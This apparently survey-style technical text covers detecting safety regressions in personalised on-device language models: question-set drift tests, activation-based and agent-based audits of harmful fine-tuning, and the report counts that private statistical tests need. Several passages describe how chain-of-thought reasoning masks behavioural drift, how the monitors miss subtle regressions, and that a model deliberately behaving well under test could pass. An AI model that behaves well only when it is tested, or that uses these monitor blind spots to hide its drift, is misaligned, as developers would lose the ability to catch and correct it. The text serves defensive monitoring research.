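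Comparing the personal model with its base model also removes effects common to both, such as those of a difficult question or a software update that changes how the phone generates text. If the phone stores the adapter separately, it can run the base model by switching the adapter off, so it needs no second download. The comparison can't correct for users who opt out, and it hides any fault that the base model already has.

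The answers need privacy protection even if the test questions are public. The adapter was trained on the owner's data, so any answer that depends on the adapter also depends on that data. If a personal model readily answers a question about poisons that the base model refuses, the owner's history may well contain a lot of toxicology. A differential privacy guarantee has to cover this indirect dependence too.

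In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested how well an attacker could tell which records had been used to train a small adapter. Their best attack ranked a training record above an unused one with probability up to 0.775, where guessing would give 0.5. The attacks were stronger when they compared the fine-tuned model with the original, as side-by-side testing also does. However, the attacker had full access to the weights, and a developer who receives one bit a week learns far less. The result shows that an adapter's small size doesn't make it harmless, but it provides little evidence about how much a single bit leaks.

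A phone can compute $D$ locally and send one bit showing whether $D$ crossed a threshold. It should not report each answer separately, because the privacy budgets for separate reports add up.

### How small a change the test questions can detect

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) offers the best evidence on how precise such a test can be. The study ran two open models on rented servers: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not.

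Kaplan used three question sets. The first has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources its task doesn't need. The second has 30 about whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. The third set is 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A larger language model scores every answer as aligned or not.

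Kaplan chose the first two sets after a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour. In that run, harmful training lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points and the oversight score by about 16, but any change in the overall score was within the noise. A phone that averaged everything into one safety score could miss drops of that size.

Every model answered every question twice, to show how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. On self-interest, a model's two readings typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, the number expected by chance.

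Kaplan then created regressions of known strength by varying the share of subtly harmful answers in the fine-tuning data from none to all. Each run used 6,000 medical questions with answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
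|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not run | not run | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often, so reasoning had been hiding the change. Even a short stretch of reasoning hid most of it. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before it finished, reduced the drop in aligned answers at 75% harmful data from 20.9 points to 4.7.

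Kaplan suggests that training on plain questions and answers mainly changes how a model answers directly, and has less effect on what it does after reasoning. If so, fine-tuning on a phone's message history could have the same effect, because messages contain no reasoning either. Shortening the model's reasoning to save battery could then bring out behaviour that a test with full reasoning had missed, so the device should test the model with both full and shortened reasoning.

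Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. For the self-interest questions, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. For the 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions. A better scorer would barely help, because the scorer caused only 2% to 16% of the variability and the models' randomness caused most of the rest.

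To convert these figures to the running example's standard, suppose a phone sends a 1 when its personal model does worse than the base model by more than 2.33 standard errors, which happens by chance for 1% of unchanged models. To be flagged 90% of the time, a model must then get worse by about 1.29 times Kaplan's figures, or roughly 4 to 14 points on self-interest and 14 to 30 on harmful requests. In earlier experiments, some harmless datasets raised harmful-answer rates by more than 60 points, which this test would easily catch.

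A fleet of phones can reveal smaller changes than any one phone can. Suppose every personal model lost 2 points on a test whose smallest detectable change, by Kaplan's definition, is 6.5 points. The loss would be too small to detect on any single phone, but the share of phones sending a 1 would rise from 1% to about 7%, provided the noise is independent from phone to phone. That is plausible if the noise comes mostly from the models' own randomness.

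Some features of Kaplan's design don't carry over to phones. The reference in the table is a matched model trained on correct advice, but a phone has no harmless version of its owner's history to train such a model on. It can compare the fine-tuned model only with the base model, so $D$ includes whatever fine-tuning does regardless of content. Training on correct advice alone lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off, though Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance. A developer looking for safety regressions would want to count such losses anyway. The 70-billion-parameter scorer is also too big for a phone. Readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is a good reason to run both models on the same device in the same session.

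Kaplan argues that the scorer needn't be accurate, because its biases cancel when it grades both versions of a model. The error formula partly supports this: if sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, the measured difference shrinks by a factor of J but keeps its sign. However, they may differ between versions. Fiedler had one judge grade two unrelated models on biology questions. The first was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but it scored 12.7 points lower in the judge's raw grades. A base model and its fine-tuned version are much more alike than those two models, so the error should usually be smaller. Still, fine-tuning on someone's messages deliberately changes a model's style, and style can sway a judge. Kaplan's repeat readings cannot rule this out, because they compare a model with itself.

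The questions also look like test questions, and two judges rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked more like tests, which suggests that this resemblance doesn't hide accidental regressions. However, a model that deliberately behaved well when tested could still pass.

### Reading the weights or the training data

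Software on the phone can also examine how the adapter changes the model's internal activations, without generating any answers. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through the base model and the fine-tuned model and subtracts one set of activations from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features, then filters out features linked to writing style, and the size of the remaining difference is the score. A developer could train the autoencoder once on the base model and ship it to every phone.

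In standard fine-tuning of a half-billion-parameter model, the score almost perfectly separated clean models from those whose training data was only 1% harmful, with an AUROC of 1.000. (Ran and colleagues used the same measure, on which 0.5 is guessing.) For small adapters, the kind a personal model is likely to use, AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. If the scores of clean and contaminated adapters follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of clean adapters would catch only about 15% to 22% of contaminated ones.

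It's also unclear whether CANARY would detect a safety regression caused by harmless training data, which can happen in a personal model. CANARY looks for harmful training data, and it correctly ignored a harmless legal persona and random text, but those controls don't show how its score would respond to such a regression. Kaplan's internal readings followed the harmful share closely, even when reasoning hid the change in Qwen's answers, but they also responded to harmless training. Training on correct advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading by about twice the additional shift caused by harmful answers. If a phone reported every large internal change, most reports would therefore show only that the model had been fine-tuned.

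Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave a language model much more access. Their auditor could read the training data, question both the original and fine-tuned models, run benchmarks and write code before assigning a risk score. They tested it on eight models fine-tuned with disguised harmful intent and five fine-tuned innocently, auditing each one 20 times. With all its tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate. When it could only question the two models, it detected 1.4%. The false-positive rate is imprecise because 1% of the 100 audits of innocent models is a single audit.

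An auditor of this kind is too large for a phone, but it could run inside an enclave that already holds a customer's training data. Its main difficulty was subtle damage from innocent data, and it often gave high risk scores to models fine-tuned without harmful intent. Some of those scores were justified because the fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. Egler and colleagues counted these as false positives because nobody had intended harm, but a developer monitoring for safety regressions would count them as correct detections. The 56.2% figure therefore does not measure how well the auditor would detect regressions.

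## How many reports a trusted collector needs

Under central privacy, a trusted collector adds noise only to the total. The number of reports it needs depends on ε and on how much a regressed fleet's reports differ from a healthy fleet's. Private testing theory uses two statistical distances to measure that difference.

### Two distances between a healthy and a regressed fleet

The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event:

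$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

For a yes-or-no report, the total variation distance is the difference between the two flag rates, 0.015 − 0.010 = 0.005. The best test that uses a single report has an advantage of the same size, so one report provides almost no information about the fleet.

The squared Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

$$H^2(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2.$$

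In the running example, the flagged outcome contributes (0.1225 − 0.1000)² ≈ 0.000505 to the sum, and the unflagged outcome contributes about 0.000006. Half the total is about 0.000256.

Hellinger distance is useful because it accumulates predictably over independent reports. If one report has squared distance $H^2$, a batch of $n$ has squared distance $1-(1-H^2)^n$. Canonne and colleagues prove that this equals the advantage of a particular randomised test, whose probability of raising an alarm depends on how well each hypothesis explains the data. In the running example, the advantage reaches two-thirds at about 4,300 exact reports.

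The two distances can rank problems differently by difficulty. A rise from 50% to 50.5% has the same total variation distance as a rise from 1% to 1.5%, but its squared Hellinger distance is about 20 times smaller. A count of common events varies much more by chance than a count of rare ones, so the same half-point rise is harder to detect. Without privacy noise, detecting the rise from 50% would take about 20 times as many reports.

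### Sampling error and privacy noise

For yes-or-no reports, Canonne and colleagues give the sample complexity as

$$\Theta\left(\frac{1}{H^2(P,Q)}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}\right).$$

The symbol Θ means that the number of reports needed lies between two fixed multiples of this expression, whatever the two flag rates and ε are. The first term accounts for ordinary chance variation, which is present even when reports are exact. The second accounts for the noise added for privacy. For the running example, the expression is about 3,900 + 200/ε. The two terms are equal at ε ≈ 0.05, and the privacy term is larger when ε is below that.

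The second term follows from the size of the noise. A regressed fleet sends about $n\times\mathrm{TV}$ more flags than a healthy one, and the noise on the count is typically about 1/ε. The extra flags clearly exceed the noise once $n$ is a few times 1/(ε·TV).

Cleverer tests can't avoid this requirement. Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2017) prove this in *Differentially Private Testing of Identity and Closeness of Discrete Distributions* with a coupling, a way to turn data from one source into data from another. Here, the coupling takes the bits from a healthy fleet, leaves every 1 alone, and changes each 0 to a 1 with probability 0.005/0.99. The result has exactly the distribution of bits from a regressed fleet, but on average only one report in 200 has changed. Changing $K$ reports can multiply the probability of an alarm by at most $e^{\varepsilon K}$, so if few reports change, a private test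 must have almost the same probability of raising an alarm for both fleets.

The same coupling gives a usable bound for the running example. Averaging $e^{\varepsilon K}$ over the random changes shows that any private test with a 1% false-alarm rate satisfies

$$\text{power}\;\le\;0.01\left(1+\frac{0.005}{0.99}\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\right)^{n}.$$

With 1,000 reports and ε = 0.1, power cannot exceed 1.7%, whereas exact reports would give about 18%. Reaching 90% power at ε = 0.1 takes at least 8,500 reports, no matter how the developer designs the test.

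### The best possible test for a yes-or-no report

For yes-or-no data, *Differentially Private Uniformly Most Powerful Tests for Binomial Data* (Awan and Slavković, 2018) identifies the test with the highest power at a given false-alarm rate among all differentially private tests of a count.

Any such test is a list of probabilities, where φ(x) is the chance of an alarm when the true count is $x$. One person can change the count by 1, so privacy requires that φ(x − 1) and φ(x) differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, and that the probabilities of no alarm do too. *Differentially Private Inference for Binomial Data* (Awan and Slavković, 2019), a longer version of the work, points out that these conditions are linear inequalities, so standard optimisation software can search for the best test numerically.

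For a count the answer also has a simple form. More flags always make a regression more likely, so the best test increases the alarm probability as fast as privacy permits:

$$\varphi(x)=\min\left\{e^{\varepsilon}\varphi(x-1),\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(1-\varphi(x-1)\bigr)\right\}.$$

At ε = 0.1, each extra flag multiplies the probability of an alarm by 1.105 until that probability is near one half. After that, each extra flag cuts the probability of no alarm by about 9.5%. Raising the probability of an alarm from 1% to 90% therefore takes about 55 extra flags. A regressed fleet sends one extra flag per 200 reports, so the collector needs about 11,000 reports, before allowing for chance variation in the count.

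Instead of storing the list, the collector can add noise to the count and raise an alarm when the result passes a threshold. This works because the curve has the same shape as the noise's cumulative distribution. The noise is the difference of two geometric random variables plus a uniform random number between −½ and ½. Awan and Slavković call its distribution Tulap, for "truncated uniform Laplace" (the truncation applies only under the looser guarantee with δ). At ε = 0.1 it is nearly indistinguishable from ordinary Laplace noise.

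The uniform part of the noise lets the collector set an exact false-alarm rate. A count without noise is always a whole number, so only certain false-alarm rates are possible. With 1,000 exact reports, a threshold of 19 flags gives a rate of about 0.7%, and a threshold of 18 gives about 1.4%. The noisy count can take any value, and its distribution in a healthy fleet is known because it is a binomial count with a 1% flag rate plus noise from a published formula. The collector can therefore calculate the threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%.

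The collector can also report a p-value, the probability that a healthy fleet would produce a noisy count at least as high as the one observed. To calculate it, the collector multiplies the binomial probability of each possible true count by the probability that adding noise to that count would give at least the observed value, then sums the products. The collector can use the same noisy count to compute a confidence interval for the flag rate. Neither calculation uses more of the privacy budget.

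The threshold depends on the healthy rate but not on the size of the regression, so the same test is the most powerful against 1.2%, 1.5% or any other higher rate. The developer needs to specify 1.5% only to work out how many reports to collect.

Awan and Slavković compared their test with the usual shortcut, which treats the noisy count as if it followed a bell curve. In simulations with 30 reports, ε = 1 and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, their test's false-alarm rate stayed very close to the target. The shortcut gave too many false alarms when the healthy rate was low and too few when it was high. Safety flags should be rare, so a developer who used the shortcut would tend to get more false alarms than planned.

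### The running example in numbers

The bell-curve shortcut is still a convenient first estimate. Laplace noise at budget ε has variance 2/ε², which adds to the variance of the count. For a false-alarm rate of 1% and 90% power, the gap between the two average counts must cover 2.33 standard deviations in the healthy fleet and 1.28 in the regressed one:

$$0.005\,n = 2.33\sqrt{0.0099\,n+\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}}+1.28\sqrt{0.014775\,n+\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}}.$$

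The table gives the solutions, along with figures that use the binomial count and the Laplace noise without the shortcut.

| Privacy budget | 3,900 + 200/ε | Bell-curve estimate | Without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 3,900 | 6,000 | 6,200 |
| ε = 1 | 4,100 | 6,200 | 6,400 |
| ε = 0.1 | 5,900 | 13,700 | 14,300 |
| ε = 0.01 | 23,900 | 105,000 | 113,000 |

At ε = 1, differential privacy adds about 160 reports to the number needed, an increase of less than 3%. At ε = 0.1 it more than doubles the number, and at ε = 0.01 it multiplies it by about 18.

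Laplace noise is more likely than a bell curve to produce extreme values, and that matters most when the noise is large. At ε = 0.1 with 13,700 reports, the bell-curve estimate puts the threshold about 43 flags above the healthy average, but the real false-alarm rate there is about 1.4%. Raising the threshold by three or four flags brings the rate back to 1% but lowers power to about 88%. Restoring 90% power requires about 14,300 reports in total. At ε = 1 the noise hardly matters, and most of the correction is needed because counts of rare events are themselves skewed towards high values.

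The table also shows that the simple formula estimates the actual numbers poorly. If privacy noise were the only source of error, the test would need about 1,100/ε reports to meet the example's standard, more than five times the formula's 200/ε. The formula's sampling term is too low by a factor of only about 1.5. For this standard, noise and sampling therefore require equal numbers of reports near ε = 0.18, whereas the formula puts the crossover at ε ≈ 0.05. At ε = 0.1, privacy noise already requires more reports than sampling does.

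The number of reports needed also depends on the separate limits set for false alarms and missed regressions. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) analyzes this dependence without privacy. One example compares a source that never produces a 1 with one that sometimes does. If the first source represents the healthy fleet and a 1 represents a flag, a single exact flag proves a regression. A developer could then demand an extremely low false-alarm rate without collecting more reports, but a lower miss rate would still require more. A formula that contains only $H^2$ omits this difference between the two kinds of error.

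In the running example, healthy fleets produce flags, so a lower false-alarm rate requires more reports. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the number needed from about 6,200 to 9,100 without privacy, and from about 14,300 to 20,000 at ε = 0.1. The private test's threshold must rise by about 23 flags for every tenfold cut, because the chance of a large Laplace error falls only exponentially with the error's size.

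These figures all assume a perfect classifier. With the imperfect classifier from the previous section, the collector needs about 13,000 reports without privacy noise and roughly 20,000 at ε = 0.1. This is a smaller proportional increase than with a perfect classifier, because false flags already make the count more variable.

They also assume that the developer knows the healthy rate. If it has to compare two periods instead, both counts carry sampling error and noise. Acharya and colleagues treat this separately as closeness testing, where neither distribution is known in advance. For the running example at ε = 0.1, the bell-curve estimate is about 21,000 reports from each period, or 42,000 in all. A developer could avoid most of this increase by measuring the healthy rate over a long period beforehand, as long as the rate stays the same.

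Large fleets have far more reports than this. With a million reports a week and ε = 0.1, the test could detect a rise from 1% to about 1.04%, and privacy noise would increase the smallest detectable rise by only about 1%. At that scale, the privacy budget hardly limits the developer, and classifier errors and shifting topics matter much more.

These totals depend on trusting the collector with exact reports. When each device adds its own noise, the number of reports needed grows as 1/(ε·TV)², the rate that Canonne and colleagues cite.

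### Reports with more than two values

A phone might send more than a yes or no, such as a severity level or the type of failure. For such reports, the best test without privacy comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result. The test takes each report $x$, computes the logarithm of $P(x)/Q(x)$ and adds up the results. Write $P$ for a regressed fleet's reports and $Q$ for a healthy fleet's, so a high total points to a regression. One rare report can have an enormous ratio, though, and noise large enough to hide it would drown out everything else. Canonne and colleagues therefore limit what each report can contribute:

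1. Compute log(P(x)/Q(x)) for each report.
2. If the result is above ε, replace it with ε. If it is below −ε′, replace it with −ε′. The second limit, ε′, is never larger than ε.
3. Add up the clamped values.
4. Add Laplace noise of scale 2.
5. Signal a regression if the total is above zero.

Every clamped value lies between −ε′ and ε, so replacing one person's report changes the sum by at most ε + ε′, which is no more than 2ε. Dividing 2ε by ε gives the noise scale of 2. The paper's introduction gives a different scale, 1/(ε(b − a)) for values clamped between a and b. That formula adds less noise as the range widens, when it should add more. At ε = 1 it could give a quarter of the noise that the guarantee requires.

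In the running example at ε = 0.1, a flag has a log-ratio of log 1.5 = 0.405, which the test clamps to 0.1. The value for a report with no flag changes from −0.0051 to −0.0011. The total then depends only on the number of flags, so the test compares a noisy count of flags with about 1.06% of the number of reports. It adds almost twice as much noise as the count needs, because the actual sensitivity is 0.101, not 0.2. The threshold is also so close to the healthy rate that a developer who wanted few false alarms would have to raise it. The Awan–Slavković test is better for yes-or-no reports.

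The clamped test is valuable because it works for every pair of distributions. To state how many reports it needs, Canonne and colleagues measure how much probability lies beyond the clamping limit:

$$\tau=\sum_x\max\{P(x)-e^{\varepsilon}Q(x),\,0\}.$$

If swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a larger value, they swap the labels. They choose ε′ so that clamping from below removes the same amount τ. What remains of each distribution, rescaled to add up to 1, is called $P'$ or $Q'$. The sample complexity of the best private test is then

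$$\Theta\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon\tau+(1-\tau)\,H^2(P',Q')}\right).$$

They explain the two parts of the denominator with a thought experiment in which every report carries a label placing it in one of two groups. The first group, a fraction τ of the reports, would be of kinds that only one of the two fleets could have sent. Without privacy, a single one of these would identify the fleet, but a private test needs about 1/ε of them. The other reports would come from $P'$ or $Q'$, which are so similar that no single report has a log-ratio beyond the clamping limits. For those, privacy increases the number of reports needed by at most a constant factor. A test could succeed using either group, and the clamped test does about as well without the labels.

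If ε is at least as large as the biggest log-ratio, the test clamps nothing and the formula reduces to 1/H². The threshold in the running example is ε = 0.41, which is consistent with privacy adding so few reports at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 2,450, less than the 3,900 it gives without privacy. A privacy requirement can't reduce the number of reports needed, but the formula describes only rates of growth, and the constants it omits are large enough to reverse a comparison like this one.

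Canonne and colleagues also show why the simpler formula for yes-or-no reports does not extend to three outcomes. For a small number $a$, they compare

$$(0,\;0.5,\;0.5)\quad\text{with}\quad\bigl(2a^{3/2},\;0.5+a-a^{3/2},\;0.5-a-a^{3/2}\bigr).$$

Suppose $a$ = 0.01 and the first distribution describes the healthy fleet. The first outcome never occurs in that fleet but makes up 0.2% of a regressed fleet's reports, while the second rises from 50% to 50.9%. Without privacy, the developer should watch for the first outcome, which requires on the order of 1,000 reports. With privacy, the noise hides a handful of reports of the first outcome. The developer can either wait for more of them, which requires on the order of 1/(a^{3/2}ε) reports in total, or count the first two outcomes together, which requires on the order of 1/a² + 1/(aε).

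At ε = 0.1, the first test needs 10,000 reports and the second needs 11,000, whereas the simple formula predicts 2,000. At ε = 0.01, they need 100,000 and 20,000, so the second test is clearly better. The simple formula is wrong because it takes its first term from the rare outcome and its second from the common one, and no single test achieves both. A developer who adds a rare "severe" category to the weekly report should therefore choose ε before choosing the test.

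Clamping at fixed limits can waste data, a loss that the constants hide. Chen, Pasupathy and Awan (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* that this happens if the log-ratio varies among the values that the test clamps. They propose choosing the limits from the data, using a little of the privacy budget to make noisy estimates of the log-ratio's extremes. With enough data, their test is as efficient as the best test without privacy. In one set of simulations, it came close to that efficiency from about 800 reports.

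Their proof that data is wasted doesn't apply to yes-or-no reports, because all flags have the same log-ratio. Their method also assumes a statistic that varies continuously, so it would suit a fleet in which each phone sent the trusted collector a finely graded safety score instead of a single bit.

### Detecting a change nobody predicted

Every test so far requires the developer to say in advance what a regression would look like. Suppose instead that each phone sends one of $k$ categories, such as the type of failure it found, and the developer wants an alarm if the mix of categories changes in any way. The developer knows the healthy mix, and the test must detect every mix whose total variation distance from it is at least $d$. *Priv'IT* (Cai, Daskalakis and Kamath, 2017) gives a private test for this problem.

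Cai and colleagues show that adding noise to every category's count and then running a standard chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, works badly when there are many categories. If 10,000 categories are equally likely and only a few hundred reports arrive, almost every count is 0 or 1. The useful evidence is the occasional category with two reports, and noise of size 10 on each count hides it. Without noise, the number of reports needed grows as the square root of $k$, the number of categories. With noise on every count, the standard analysis requires it to grow at least as fast as $k^{3/4}$.

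Adding noise only to the chi-square total, not to the counts, fails for a different reason. When a category's count is far above its expected value, one more report in that category can change the total substantially, so hiding one person's report would take too much noise.

Priv'IT combines the two approaches. It first adds noise to each count and raises an alarm if any noisy count is far from its expected value. Otherwise, it computes a chi-square-style statistic from the exact counts, limits it to between 0 and 1, and uses the result as the probability of an alarm. The first step handles the cases in which one report could change the statistic sharply, so the second step is private without adding noise to the counts.

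Ignoring logarithmic factors, Priv'IT needs a number of reports of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt{k}}{d^2},\;\frac{\sqrt{k}}{d^{3/2}\varepsilon},\;\frac{k^{1/3}}{d^{5/3}\varepsilon^{2/3}}\right\}.$$

With 10 categories, $d$ = 0.005 and ε = 0.1, the three terms are about 126,000, 89,000 and 68,000. The first and largest doesn't involve ε. Acharya and colleagues later found the optimal rate for this problem, in which privacy adds only about 12,000 to the same 126,000. Testing for any possible change takes many reports, partly because the formula has to cover the worst case, in which all the categories are common. The formula therefore doesn't account for the low variability that makes a rise in rare flags easier to see.

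Cai and colleagues also tested Priv'IT on synthetic data, looking for changes of $d$ = 0.1 at ε = 0.1. When all categories were equally likely, Priv'IT needed more reports than either of two other methods, although the more efficient of the two gave a weaker privacy guarantee. When most categories were very rare, Priv'IT needed slightly fewer reports than that method, while the other method needed 130,000 for just 400 categories. A developer with ten failure types and thousands of reports is closer to the first case unless some types hardly ever occur.

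These tests can make each kind of error up to a third of the time. The usual way to lower these error rates is to split the users into separate groups, run the test on each and take the majority verdict. *Priv'IT* and *Minimax Wasserstein Testing under Differential Privacy* (2026) both use this method. It does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because each person's report affects only one group's verdict.

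A more general method makes any ordinary test private by running it on many separate groups of reports and publishing one group's verdict at random. Cai and colleagues include a version that uses 10/ε groups, so at ε = 0.1 it needs 100 times as much data as the ordinary test. This version also returns each possible verdict at least 10% of the time, whatever the data, so it can't achieve a 1% false-alarm rate on its own.

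A developer that expects a regression to affect mainly one category needs fewer reports if it runs a separate noisy count for each of the ten categories. Each count gets a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so that the total stays below 1%. One changed report can lower one count and raise another, so each count needs noise of scale 2/ε. At ε = 0.1, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% in any one category with 90% power takes about 35,000 reports. This method would often miss a regression that raised several categories by a small amount each.

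## How many reports are needed when each device adds its own noise

If users will not trust any collector with exact reports, each phone can randomise its own bit before sending it. The standard method, randomised response, is older than differential privacy. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in the 1960s for survey questions that people tend to dodge (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013, *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*).

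### Randomised response

1. The phone works out its true bit for the week.
2. With probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) it sends that bit. Otherwise it sends the opposite bit.
3. The collector counts the 1s and corrects for the flips it expects.

A phone reports its true bit 73% of the time at ε = 1 and 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1. Either reported bit is e^ε times as likely when it matches the true bit as when it doesn't, so the method uses exactly the full privacy budget.

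Write $f=1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ for the probability of a flip. If a share $r$ of the reports are 1s, the collector estimates the true share as

$$\hat\theta=\frac{r-f}{1-2f}.$$

Suppose 10,000 phones report at ε = 1. If a healthy fleet has 100 true flags, the collector receives about 2,736 reports of 1, of which only 73 come from phones with a true flag. If no phone had a true flag, flips alone would produce about 2,689. Dividing the difference by 1 − 2f = 0.462 recovers the 100 true flags. A regressed fleet with 150 true flags sends only 23 more reports of 1, which is less than the count's standard deviation of about 45.

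### The cost for rare events

After the correction, each report has variance

$$\theta(1-\theta)+\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}.$$

The first term is ordinary sampling variation, which is 0.0099 when 1% of users have a flag. The second is the privacy noise, which is 0.92 at ε = 1 and about 100 at ε = 0.1. The privacy noise does not depend on θ, so it stays the same however rare the event is.

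By the normal approximation, the running example needs about 485,000 reports at ε = 1 and about 52 million at ε = 0.1, compared with 6,200 and 13,700 for a trusted collector. Local privacy needs more reports because every phone adds noise of size about 1/ε, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of phones. A trusted collector adds noise of that size only once.

A short calculation gives the general rate. For small ε, 1 − 2f is about ε/2, so a regression shifts the share of 1s by only about ε·TV/2. The reports behave almost like fair coin flips, each with a standard deviation of one half. The shift in the total exceeds its standard deviation once $n$ passes

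$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{TV}^2}.$$

The running example's error rates multiply this by about 13.

No other ε-private way of reporting a single bit gives more information than randomised response. Any such method is equivalent to randomised response followed by further processing, which cannot add information. *Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) relies on this equivalence.

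Duchi and colleagues prove a limit that also covers richer data. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the phones' true data, and $M_P$ and $M_Q$ the distributions of what the phones send. Then

$$D(M_P\|M_Q)+D(M_Q\|M_P)\;\le\;\min\{4,e^{2\varepsilon}\}\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio, which measures the evidence one report provides. Evidence from independent reports adds up, and a test with given error rates needs a fixed total, so the number of reports must grow at least as fast as 1/(ε²·TV²). For the running example's error rates, with ε = 0.1 and a total variation distance of 0.005, the inequality requires at least 18 million reports, whatever each phone measures.

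Local privacy makes safety monitoring so difficult because the Hellinger distance does not appear in this limit. With exact reports, detecting a rise from 50% to 50.5% takes 20 times as many reports as detecting one from 1% to 1.5%. With local reports at ε = 1, it takes only about 25% more, because the noise removes nearly all the advantage of a low baseline rate. The noise increases the number of reports needed even more for rarer events. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.15% takes about 61,000 exact reports, ten times as many as in the running example, but about 48 million local reports at ε = 1, a hundred times as many as in the running example.

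With a million local reports a week, the smallest rise from 1% that the test could reliably detect would be to about 1.35% at ε = 1 and to about 4.6% at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the test would miss the regression in the running example almost every time.

Classifier errors increase the number of reports needed by a smaller proportion under local privacy. The imperfect classifier described earlier roughly doubles the number of exact reports needed, but at ε = 1 it raises the number needed under local privacy by only about 27%, to around 620,000. False flags add little variation compared with the privacy noise, so the increase comes mostly from the smaller gap between healthy and regressed fleets.

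A larger gap therefore reduces the number of reports needed more than a lower background rate does. The fixed test questions described earlier could turn a small loss on every phone into a rise from 1% to 7% in the share of phones sending a 1. Detecting that rise takes about 3,400 local reports at ε = 1 and 360,000 at ε = 0.1.

### Looser budgets and richer reports

Developers can also reduce the number of reports needed by accepting a larger ε. In *Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Local Differential Privacy and Communication Constraints*, Pensia, Asadi and colleagues (2023) showed that for yes-or-no data, this number falls in proportion to 1/(e^ε·TV²) once ε passes 1, until e^ε reaches about H²/TV² (with H² defined without the factor of one half). Beyond that point, private testing needs at most a constant factor more reports than testing without privacy. In the running example the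 ratio is about 20, so this point is near ε = 3.

The normal approximation gives about 35,000 reports at ε = 3, still nearly six times the number needed without noise. At ε = 5 it gives about 9,600, but a budget that large offers little privacy protection on its own.

With three or more possible values, there may be a wide range of ε over which loosening privacy barely reduces the number of reports needed. Pensia and colleagues prove that some three-outcome problems have the same two distances as a yes-or-no problem but need many more reports. With the running example's distances, such a problem would need roughly 1/TV² reports from ε = 1 until about ε = 4.6, and the number would not fall close to the non-private level until about ε = 7.6.

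The reason is similar to the one for the "severe" category in the previous section. A very rare outcome may be the best evidence when reports are exact, but false reports of it obscure the true ones unless phones almost always send accurate reports. With more noise than that, the test has to rely on a slight shift between common outcomes, and sampling variation already obscures that shift so much that reducing the privacy noise hardly helps.

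A phone can send a single bit and still use richer data. Pensia and colleagues show that it can compare the likelihood ratio of its data with a threshold, then apply randomised response to the resulting bit. For ε up to 1, the number of reports this needs is within a constant factor of the best possible local method. For larger ε, a suitable one-bit method comes within logarithmic factors of the best guarantee that holds for every pair of distributions with the same two distances. The developer must still know in advance what a regressed fleet's data would look like. Pensia and colleagues later gave an efficient search for a near-optimal local method when the developer sets different limits on false alarms and missed regressions.

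### Users who hold many observations

A phone sees many replies in a week, but having it send several bits about them instead of one increases the number of phones needed. If a phone reports on $m$ replies separately and the privacy guarantee has to cover them all, each report gets a budget of only ε/m. The number of reports needed then grows by a factor of m², and since each phone supplies only $m$ of them, the developer needs $m$ times as many phones.

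*Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* (Canonne, Gentle and Singhal, 2025) shows that combining each device's observations before adding noise avoids this loss. Suppose each phone holds $m$ flips of a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + a, and reports, by randomised response, only whether most of its flips were heads. For small $a$, the bias of that bit is of order √m·a. The number of phones needed is inversely proportional to the square of the bias, so it falls about $m$-fold. The privacy budget covers all the flips a phone holds, because the phone sends nothing except the randomised bit.

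Their main results concern tests for any change in a distribution over $k$ categories. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of users is of order

$$\frac{k^{3/2}}{m\,d^2\varepsilon^2},$$

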